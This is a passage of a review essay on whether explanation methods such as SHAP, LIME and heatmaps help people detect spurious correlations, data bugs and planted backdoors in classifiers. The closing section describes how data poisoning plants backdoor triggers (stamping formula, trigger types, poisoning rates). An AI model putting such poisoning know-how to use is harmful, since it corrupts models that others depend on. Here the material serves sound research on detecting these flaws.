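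The formula gives two blank patches a score of exactly 1, because only the constants remain. Suppose a hospital tag covers 5% of an X-ray and the mask is blank everywhere else. A blank heatmap would then score about 0.95, although it doesn't show the tag. Against a mask that covers most of the picture, the same heatmap would score close to zero. This may be why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did badly on the strict background mask. Squaring shrinks small values relative to large ones, which leaves much of the heatmap nearly blank.

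Binder and colleagues prove that the expected structural similarity (SSIM) between two heatmaps is lowest when they have no covariance, as with pure noise. A noisy method can therefore seem to distinguish a flawed model from a normal one, even though its heatmaps would differ between any two models.

SSIM can also be high when two heatmaps disagree about which pixels matter most. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues used VarGrad to explain two networks' predictions on pictures of clothing. One network was trained on clothing and the other on ordinary photos. The heatmaps had an SSIM of 0.87, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.03.

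Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling two heatmaps similar. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) uses a threshold of 0.99, based on earlier work that related SSIM to how similar pictures look to people.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

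The 2022 study used three tasks: estimating the age group of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. The researchers planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class.

They checked each model with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the planted class, added the signal, and measured how often the prediction changed to that class:

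spurious score = P(prediction becomes the planted class after adding the signal)

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays changes 180 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The engineer could use the same check to confirm her suspicion about the hospital tag. The researchers called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85 on a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 on all three signals for every class.

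The study excluded models between those limits, so its results apply only to strong reliance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a newer collection of 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Researchers can adjust the strength of the reliance.

The researchers then defined three measures. For heatmaps, each one is an SSIM value:

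- Known-signal detection compares the flawed model's heatmap for an image with the signal to a mask that covers only the signal. Higher is better.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed and normal models' heatmaps for an image without the signal. A high value means that the flawed model looks normal, so lower is better.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for an image with the signal. If they look alike, a person could blame the normal model for a flaw it doesn't have, so lower is better here too. A second version compares the normal model's heatmap directly with the mask.

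The table gives the results for the tag. The three numbers in each cell are for hands, knees and dogs.

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
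| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation was the best method for locating the known tag and the worst on every other measure. A likely explanation is that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports. A tag has sharp edges, so it would stand out whether or not the model uses it.

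Guided Backpropagation also does well on at least one perturbation benchmark. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies, it clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

Guided Backpropagation does slightly better if we subtract the last column of the table from the first. The difference shows how much better the heatmap matches the tag when the model really uses it. It is 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for Guided Backpropagation, against 0.21, 0.06 and 0.02 for Integrated Gradients. Someone with a trustworthy model for comparison might do as well with Guided Backpropagation as with any other method here. But the engineer has only one model, and she would see a highlighted tag whether or not the model used it. On the dog photos, the plain gradient's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the flawed one.

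The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal the flaw. But for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the two models' heatmaps scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity by the researchers' own rule. The difference could come from the flaw or from noise. We can't tell which without knowing how much heatmaps differ between two normal models, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

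The measure also doesn't distinguish between a person not knowing that a tag matters and the images she inspects not containing one. If she inspects a tagged X-ray, the heatmap may well highlight the tag even though nobody warned her about it.

The blur was much harder to detect. Known-signal detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks. Even a perfect heatmap would only highlight the background, so the user would still have to work out that the problem was the blur, not something in the background.

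The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that are not heatmaps. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them explicitly, but it detected the blur less reliably. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, a statistical test showed no difference between flawed and normal models. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmap methods. An automatic variant, which finds concepts by segmenting images, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

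Influence functions worked when the test image contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it. They could also be falsely reassuring, because a common quality measure, the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, rose when the model was flawed. That makes sense for the hospital tag, since all the tagged training images belong to one class.

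### The trial with 200 people

The second human trial had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale, using SmoothGrad, TCAV, influence functions or, in a control group, only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

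| | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad and TCAV helped participants without a warning tell the two models apart. Without explanations, these participants gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still gave the normal model a 4 but lowered the flawed one to 3, a statistically significant drop. Influence functions also lowered the flawed model's rating, but participants were just as cautious about the normal model, which suggests general doubt. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations were effective for this group because none led participants to reject the flawed model, but that is a stronger conclusion than the medians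 support.

A drop in the median rating from 4 to 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using a model, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The drop could still be useful if every doubtful rating led to a closer check. The median also doesn't show how many people rejected the model outright, and a team may need only one person who finds the flaw and can explain it.

The warning was of limited help. With SmoothGrad, it changed neither median. With TCAV, it led participants to reject the flawed model but also made them more critical of the normal one, so the gap between the two remained one point. Participants who had a warning but no explanations rated the flawed model higher.

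This fits poorly with the researchers' advice that explanations can identify a visible signal if the user knows about it in advance. The computed measures support that advice, but only the TCAV results from the trial do. SmoothGrad gave a fair amount of weight to the known tag, with scores of 0.49 to 0.76, yet participants who were warned and used it still gave ratings in the middle of the scale.

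### False alarms and base rates

The false alarm measure is based on the similarity between pictures. It doesn't show how often people wrongly conclude that a model is flawed, which is what an engineer would need to know.

Suppose 5% of the models a company reviews have a spurious correlation. Reviewers with heatmaps raise an alarm for 80% of the flawed models and 40% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

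- 50 are flawed, and reviewers raise an alarm for 40 of them.
- 950 are sound, and reviewers raise an alarm for 380 of them.

Only 40 of the 420 alarms are right, or 9.5%. In general, with hit rate h, false alarm rate f and share of flawed models p,

P(flawed given an alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Catching every flawed model would barely help the reviewers, since only 11.6% of their alarms would be right. Reducing the false alarm rate from 40% to 5% instead would raise that figure to 46%. A benchmark that only rewards highlighting the tag when the model uses it measures something closer to the hit rate, so it could favor the wrong method, and Guided Backpropagation is an obvious candidate.

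The share of flawed models also affects how many alarms are correct. If half the models in an experiment are flawed, 67% of the same reviewers' alarms are correct. A method could look good in such an experiment but produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use if flawed models are rarer there.

Alarms can be useful even if few of them are correct, as long as each is quick to check. The engineer can paste the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and compute the spurious score in minutes, so ten checks per real flaw might be acceptable. A missing alarm is also informative. In the example, only 10 of the 580 models without an alarm (1.7%) are flawed, compared with 5% of all models. But this quick check requires a specific suspicion, and a reviewer who only feels that the heatmaps look odd doesn't know what to paste onto the X-rays.

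### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues criticize all three measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their test, two of the measures barely distinguished an ideal explanation method, which highlights a planted stripe when the model relies on it, from one that outputs random noise. On known-signal detection, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the random ones 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996.

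The problem may lie partly in how they applied SSIM. The constants in the formula depend on the range of brightness values set in the software. If that range is 0 to 255 but the heatmap runs from 0 to 1, the constants outweigh everything else, and any two heatmaps score close to 1. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues got less than 0.00023 for two random images, so their results probably don't have this problem. Regardless of scale, the measures can't be used to compare one kind of explanation with another, because they use different similarity functions for heatmaps, concepts and training examples.

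Cardozo and colleagues propose to replace the human reader with a trained classifier:

1. Train 100 networks with a planted signal and 100 without it.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it is flawed.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy in the last step. A score of 0.5 is chance for every kind of explanation. In the test with artificial methods, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 and the random ones 0.512. The ideal method scored below 1 because its heatmaps look the same for flawed and normal networks when the image has no stripe and belongs to another class.

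The researchers planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image in two datasets of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of 3D scenes. On flat shapes, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and a method that ranks influential training examples scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On 3D scenes, Integrated Gradients did better than the ranking method, scoring at least 0.98 with every signal, while the ranking method scored between 0.68 and 0.87. A method that extracts concepts scored between 0.57 and 0.74 across both datasets.

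Surprisingly, on the 3D scenes, the classifier identified flawed networks at least 98% of the time even from heatmaps for images without the planted signal and for classes unrelated to it, although the researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. This is evidence against the idea that heatmaps of untagged X-rays contain no trace of the tag.

But the classifier had a large advantage over the engineer, who has one network and no examples of the flaw. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, and the flawed ones all had the same planted signal as the flawed networks in the test. It could also have used any other systematic difference between the two groups of networks. High scores therefore don't show that anyone can detect an unknown signal this way. A more convincing test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and then test whether it can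 detect a different signal, such as a blur.

### Looking beyond a single test image

If the engineer's sample contains no tagged X-rays, she can also look for the flaw in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows. The researchers added a red patch to training images of sheep, and the network learned to rely on it, so it often mistook sheep without a patch for cows. Grad-CAM can't highlight the patch when applied to one of these errors, because the test image doesn't contain it. The paper's method instead finds the training image that most influenced the prediction and highlights the pixels that mattered, which in the example were the red patch. The more training images had the patch, the more weight the method gave it.

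This approach relies on a search through the training set rather than a lucky choice of test image, but the engineer needs access to that set and still has to recognize the patch as a problem.

Software can also cluster the heatmaps of many images, so that a group of X-rays with a highlighted corner stands out. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested one such method, SpRAy, with little data and very few images that break the spurious pattern. It performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. But they found that methods which use explanations to correct a flawed model generally did better than methods that don't. Explanations may therefore be more useful for repairing a flaw than for discovering it, since most of these repair methods require knowing which images carry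 the spurious feature.

Sun and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about detection. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, they found that SHAP and Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, did best at identifying spurious correlations, and they call both reliable. But SHAP scored lowest of the 15 methods against the relaxed mask in the 2020 study with birds and dogs, so method rankings differ even between tests with planted flaws.

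### Planted words in text

Spurious correlations in text are often easier to define, because the feature can be a single word. Attribution methods can still disagree widely about that word's importance. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), the plain gradient ranked "eastwood" highest in a sentence from a film review, while LIME and Gradient × Input ranked it lowest. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

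To learn which methods to trust, the researchers planted made-up words in two collections of film reviews and one of online comments. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second special word also appears.
- Two words determine the label by their order.

They enlarged each collection by 20% with altered texts and trained two kinds of network on the result, BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence. These networks were almost always right on new texts where only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance, so the planted words had to be the reason for the difference.

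The main score was precision at k, where k is the number of planted words that form the shortcut:

precision at k = planted words among the k top-ranked words / k

The researchers averaged this over all test texts. The table shows the lowest and highest averages for selected settings of each method, across the nine combinations of text collection and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
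| Gradient (L2) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Even on the same network, a method that did well on an easy shortcut could do poorly on a harder one. On long film reviews, Gradient × Input found the single-word shortcut every time in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second word. LIME was rarely the best, but none of its results were as bad as the worst result from the two gradient methods.

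Small technical choices mattered just as much, so a benchmark result for "the gradient" means little without those details. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and the software has to turn it into one score. The L2 version treats the list as a vector and takes its length, while another common version averages the numbers. For a gradient of (3, −3), the length is about 4.2 and the average is 0, because the two values cancel out. On BERT, averaging reduced precision from at least 0.87 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used averages found planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

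Precision can also understate how much a person would have to read. For one shortcut in the online comments, the L2 gradient on the LSTM had a precision of 0.54, but a reader would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both planted words. Typically one was near the top of the ranking and the other was far down. Someone who saw only the higher-ranked word would form the wrong hypothesis, because that word has no effect by itself.

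The study had no human participants, and each result comes from a single training run. Its planted words also look strange, so people would probably notice them more easily than an ordinary word such as "Posting", which Ribeiro and colleagues found in their newsgroup classifier.

The procedure is still useful for choosing a method. A developer can plant the kind of flaw she is worried about in a copy of her own model and see which method finds it. The result is more relevant to her than a ranking of methods tested on another network, but it only tests for flaws she has already thought of.

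## How practitioners use explanations to look for bugs

In the trials with hospital tags and dog breeds, the experimenters chose which images people saw. A developer with a real model has to choose the cases herself, read the explanations, work out what might be wrong and check whether she is right.

### Choosing which cases to inspect

Many tests of explanations either plant a flaw in every test example or show people only the examples that contain it. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) object that people then don't have to search for the flawed examples, because the experimenters have already chosen them using knowledge a developer wouldn't have.

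In one example, researchers took sentences from film reviews, deleted every negative one that contained the word "movie", so the word appeared only in positive ones, and trained a BERT model on the rest. On ordinary test sentences containing "movie", the model was right 47.5% of the time, about as good as guessing. The flaw is easy to notice in explanations of those sentences and invisible in the others, but fewer than 3.3% of the test sentences contain the word. A developer who reads 20 random explanations has at most a 49% chance of coming across it. A highlighted "movie" in one positive review wouldn't look very strange, so she may need to see it twice, which has at most a 14% chance of happening.

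She would do better to start with the model's mistakes. If the model got 8% of the other sentences wrong (an invented figure), about 18% of all its mistakes would be on sentences containing "movie".

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 18 people with machine-learning experience each had an hour to review a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had chosen the training photos so that every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and the model would use water to recognize hooded mergansers. They also made the model rely on incomplete features, such as red for pine grosbeaks, whose females are yellow. Participants had SmoothGrad heatmaps, written lists of the features the model used for each species, a search function and a confusion matrix (a table of how often the model mistakes each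 class for each of the others).

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. On average they found 3.5 bugs along with a suitable fix, and the best found seven. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers also took participants through four specific failures after letting them explore. The study had no group without explanations, so we don't know how many bugs people would have found from the photos and the confusion matrix alone.

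Participants mostly opened the cells of the confusion matrix that showed many errors, which led them to flaws like the cactus, which caused mistakes because some test woodpeckers had no cactus. They rarely thought to look for wrong features behind correct predictions unless the researchers nudged them. The water was one such feature, because the test mergansers were on water too, and the hospital tag would be another. Some participants came across these flaws by accident while investigating an error. Others spotted "cactus" or "water" in the lists of features, which cover many images and so don't depend on choosing the right photo. But the lists are expensive, because crowd workers first have to describe what the heatmaps highlight.

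Participants also struggled to explain rare errors. When the model labeled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, only two of them proposed a plausible cause. The others wanted more examples to compare.

### Reading the explanation

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

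score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The plots of a GAM are therefore the model itself, and their faithfulness is perfect by construction.

The researchers altered the census data to include problems that data scientists had described in interviews, and added two questions that tested general judgment.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
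| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked if the model would still work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

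Participants noticed the four flaws in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers asked directly about the affected features and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Low faithfulness can't explain all of these misses, because choosing explanations by a faithfulness benchmark could not have given the six GAM users a better one. Even if those users had made all 11 discoveries, they would still have missed 13 of their 24 chances.

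A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists suggests that many couldn't read the plots properly. For each of the three types of plot, at most 5.6% accurately described what the score axis measured. The researchers showed about half of the respondents plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but considered it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness as low.

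People who used a GAM read the plots more accurately than people who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort. Respondents with more machine-learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model.

### Forming and checking a hypothesis

The false ages produced a visible spike at 38 in the plots. One participant noticed it but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages, found that the result agreed with SHAP and reported the highest possible confidence. That check couldn't expose the flaw, because it used the same altered data. Counting how many high earners were exactly 38 would have been more useful.

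Balayn and colleagues saw similar mistakes. One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on color for most species, then looked for more images that supported this idea and stopped searching for other bugs. Some assumed that whatever a heatmap highlighted on a correctly classified photo must be a sensible feature, which can lead people to miss spurious correlations. Only half the participants used the search function, although it let them test a suspicion across many photos.

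Experience changes how people work but doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave SHAP to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists to explore data on *Titanic* passengers. The experts began with their own hypotheses and used SHAP as a secondary check, while the novices let the plots guide them. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, but blamed SHAP. Only two recognized that the fault lay in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped reveal it.

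### Extra material and unearned trust

An explanation that doesn't help may do harm. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% it would get by predicting that everyone passes.

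The researchers asked 83 people recruited online to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. The baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. A second group (27) also saw accuracy statistics. A third group (28) saw all of this plus short profiles of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. All the information was correct, but none of it showed what the model based its predictions on.

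The last column of the table gives the share of variation between participants that the condition accounts for, calculated from the reported F statistics as 2F / (2F + 80).

| Measure | Comparison group | All material | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% | 14% |
| Followed the model into error | 75.3% | 89.3% | 11% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 25.3 | 11% |
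| Satisfaction with the explanation | 26.4 | 34.2 | 15% |

The trust result is relative to the baseline group, and the other results are relative to the other two groups combined. These effects are fairly large for a change as small as adding a few charts.

The results on fairness are weaker. The baseline group rated the model as less fair across race than the other groups did (3.9 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.035). This was the only significant difference among four fairness questions, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing all four. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out the full rule.

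The extra material was somewhat misleading as well as irrelevant. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model fails every Black man. Part of the effect may come from that choice rather than from the amount of information. The material also included no attribution scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about heatmaps or SHAP in particular. But it shows that people can become more satisfied with an explanation while their judgment of the model gets worse.

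### Simulating the user

Because studies like these can cover only a few explanation methods, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose to screen methods first with an algorithm that receives the same information as a user. They call this a simulated evaluation, or SimEval. For the missing ages in the study by Kaur and colleagues, it works as follows:

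1. Draw many random samples from the census data and plant the false ages in about half of them.
2. Train an income model on each sample.
3. For each model, collect a set of people from the data, with the model's prediction and the explanation for each person.
4. Train a neural network to tell from such a set whether the model has the bug.
5. Test the network on sets from new models.

The researchers repeat this for each explanation method. They use the network's accuracy in the last step to forecast how useful that method will be for this task.

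They then gave the same task to online workers, 20 for each type of explanation. The workers practiced on 15 examples with feedback and answered 15 more without it. A second task was to say whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise a model's predicted price. For a third task, guessing a model's output, they took the human results from an earlier study by others. That study included Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a simple rule.

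| Task | Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the false ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Guess the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
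| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The simulation identified the helpful explanations in all three tasks. This is the best evidence so far that an inexpensive test can predict usefulness, and it probably works because the test is built around the task. LIME was the best explanation for predicting the effect of a change but of little use for detecting the false ages, so no general ranking of LIME and SHAP could have been right for both tasks. LIME's success on the furniture task makes sense because its weights estimate how the output changes near the input, whereas a positive SHAP score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

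The algorithm's accuracy correlates with people's accuracy at 0.995 across the four conditions of the first task and at 0.94 across the four conditions of the second. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, so only the first is significant, though the second is close. Both correlations mostly reflect the gap between explanations that help and explanations that don't. Among the three that didn't help with the furniture task, the algorithm did best with SHAP and people did worst with it, though none of these differences were significant for people. The algorithm's results are therefore good for ruling out weak methods, but not for choosing between similar ones.

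A simulation can also help researchers choose how many cases to show. When the network was given SHAP explanations for only one person per model, it detected the false ages 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 84% with ten people and nearly perfect with 100. The researchers therefore showed the workers scatter plots covering 1,000 people.

Evidence from professional work is thinner. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a simulation with an earlier trial in which fraud analysts reviewed online purchases. The analysts lost 9.2% of the possible revenue through wrong decisions when they saw only the model's score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% when they also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The simulated losses were 9.7% without explanations and between 7.1% and 10.3% with them. Neither test found a significant benefit from explanations,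 but the error margins were so wide that this is only weak evidence that the simulation and the trial agree. The simulation predicted the analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's score did.

The evidence for heatmaps is even thinner. Chen and colleagues simulated one bug from the dog-breed trials, wrong labels in the training data. The algorithm detected it more than 95% of the time from the model's predictions, but only 50% to 65% from heatmaps. This fits the earlier finding that participants relied on the predictions. The researchers couldn't recreate the spurious backgrounds because the original code wasn't available, so they have no result for the flaw that heatmaps are most often supposed to reveal.

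### What the simulation leaves out

A SimEval measures whether an explanation contains information that a trained algorithm can use, not whether an analyst reads the chart correctly or explains away a spike at 38. With enough training data, an algorithm can also learn to ignore irrelevant charts like those in the bar exam study, but people may not. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a trial in which people matched documents as a stand-in for assigning papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, yet these participants made significantly worse decisions.

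Theory gives a reason to expect such differences. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help only a reader who misses some of the information in the input, and an algorithm may miss different information than a person does. But the proof assumes that the model is known. In the search for false ages the model is unknown, and an explanation can add information because the software queries the model to produce it.

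The algorithm also learns from hundreds of models whose flaw the researchers have already identified, and the online workers practiced on the same bug with feedback. Both tests therefore measure how well an explanation helps in recognizing a known kind of bug. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues had no such practice, and most missed the bug.

Language models could stand in for participants without being trained on the bug. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven of them to repeat a user study that compared two types of explanation. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though agreement varied by model. *ConSim* (2025) applies the idea to concept-based explanations, at a scale that would be impractical with people, and presents the results as a reason to invest in human studies rather than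 replace them.

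## Finding backdoor triggers in image classifiers

Someone who plants a backdoor in a model knows which feature changes its output, and can compare a heatmap or a person's guess with that feature. This makes the results less subjective than those from studies of developers at work, which always involve some judgment about who found what because two people can describe the same bug differently.

### How poisoning plants a trigger

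Attackers often plant a backdoor by data poisoning, and researchers copy the technique. They

1. choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target class, such as "tench", a kind of fish,
2. stamp the trigger onto some of the training images and change the labels of those images to "tench", and
3. train the network on the stamped and ordinary images together.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, describe the stamping with a formula:

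x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The stamped images have only the trigger and the label in common, so the network learns to connect the two. It still classifies images without the trigger much as before, because most of its training data is ordinary.

The images x and x′ differ only where M is 1. If the network labels a photo "harvester" and the stamped copy "tench", the stamped pixels caused the change, regardless of what a person thinks the network should use. But the network may not use every stamped pixel. A network that reacts only to the top left corner of the square would make the same mistakes, and an accurate heatmap would highlight only that corner.

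### Overlap with the trigger and repair of the error

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers, 12 from each of three network designs. Half of the models had one trigger, a gray square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, color or shape, and each trigger had its own target class. The triggers appeared in the bottom right corner or at random positions. The researchers tested seven attribution methods on 100 photos per model.

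For each heatmap, software traced the edges of the highlighted areas and drew the smallest box around them. One score is the IoU of this box and the trigger. The other is the recovering rate. The software replaces everything inside the box with pixels from the original photo and checks whether the model returns to the correct label:

recovering rate = photos that regain their correct label / photos tested

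The two scores often rank methods differently, as the four examples in the table show. Feature ablation, a method related to Occlusion, blanks out fixed groups of pixels.

| Network and trigger | Best IoU | Same method's recovering rate | Best recovering rate | Same method's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 20-pixel square, corner | Guided Grad-CAM, 0.62 | 0.82 | Grad-CAM, 1.00 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, eight textures, random position | Guided Grad-CAM, 0.66 | 0.89 | LIME, 1.00 | 0.21 |
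| AlexNet, eight shapes, random position | Gradient, 0.60 | 0.85 | LIME, 0.97 | 0.13 |
| VGG-16, 60-pixel square, corner | Occlusion, 0.54 | 0.45 | Feature ablation, 0.64 | 0.50 |

In the first and third rows, the method that repaired the most errors had the worst IoU of the seven methods. The method with the best IoU also had the best recovering rate, or tied for the best, for only 12 of the 36 models. LIME had the best or tied-best recovering rate for 22 models, but it had the best or tied-best IoU for only two.

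Large boxes explain much of this. Suppose the trigger is 20 pixels wide and the heatmap produces a box 50 pixels wide around it. The IoU is only 400/2,500 = 0.16, but restoring the box removes the whole trigger, so the error disappears. In one example of the opposite, a box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the remaining sliver still fooled the network. This supports the suspicion that a network may need only part of its trigger, in which case IoU with the full trigger scores some accurate heatmaps too low.

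However, a box around the entire photo restores everything and so gets the best possible recovering rate. Lin and colleagues also counted the altered pixels that remained after the repair, but the same box gets a perfect score on that measure too. Their main conclusion, that only LIME uncovers the entire trigger, therefore deserves some caution.

The results also depend on how the methods divide up an image. Occlusion moves its square in fixed steps, which can line up well with a trigger in the corner. For the 60-pixel trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's IoU was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was at random positions.

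*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to prevent methods from gaining by highlighting everything. Its evaluation restores individual pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and can stop after restoring as many as the trigger contains. The paper tests nine methods but leaves out LIME, SHAP and Occlusion as unreliable and slow, so its ranking can't confirm or overturn LIME's lead.

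### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in one network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. The triggers come in three types:

- Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into a photo: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. They worked on 92% to 98% of test photos.
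- Style triggers change the look of the whole photo so that it resembles jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. They worked 82% to 100% of the time.
- Natural-feature triggers are objects that already appear in some photos: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The researchers only had to change the labels of those photos. These triggers worked 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers altered only about one training photo in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger, and relabeled only about one in 1,500 for each natural-feature trigger. Half of the patch and style triggers work on any photo, while the rest work on only one class. The strawberry trigger, for example, makes the classifier label a red wolf as a goose but has no such effect on other animals.

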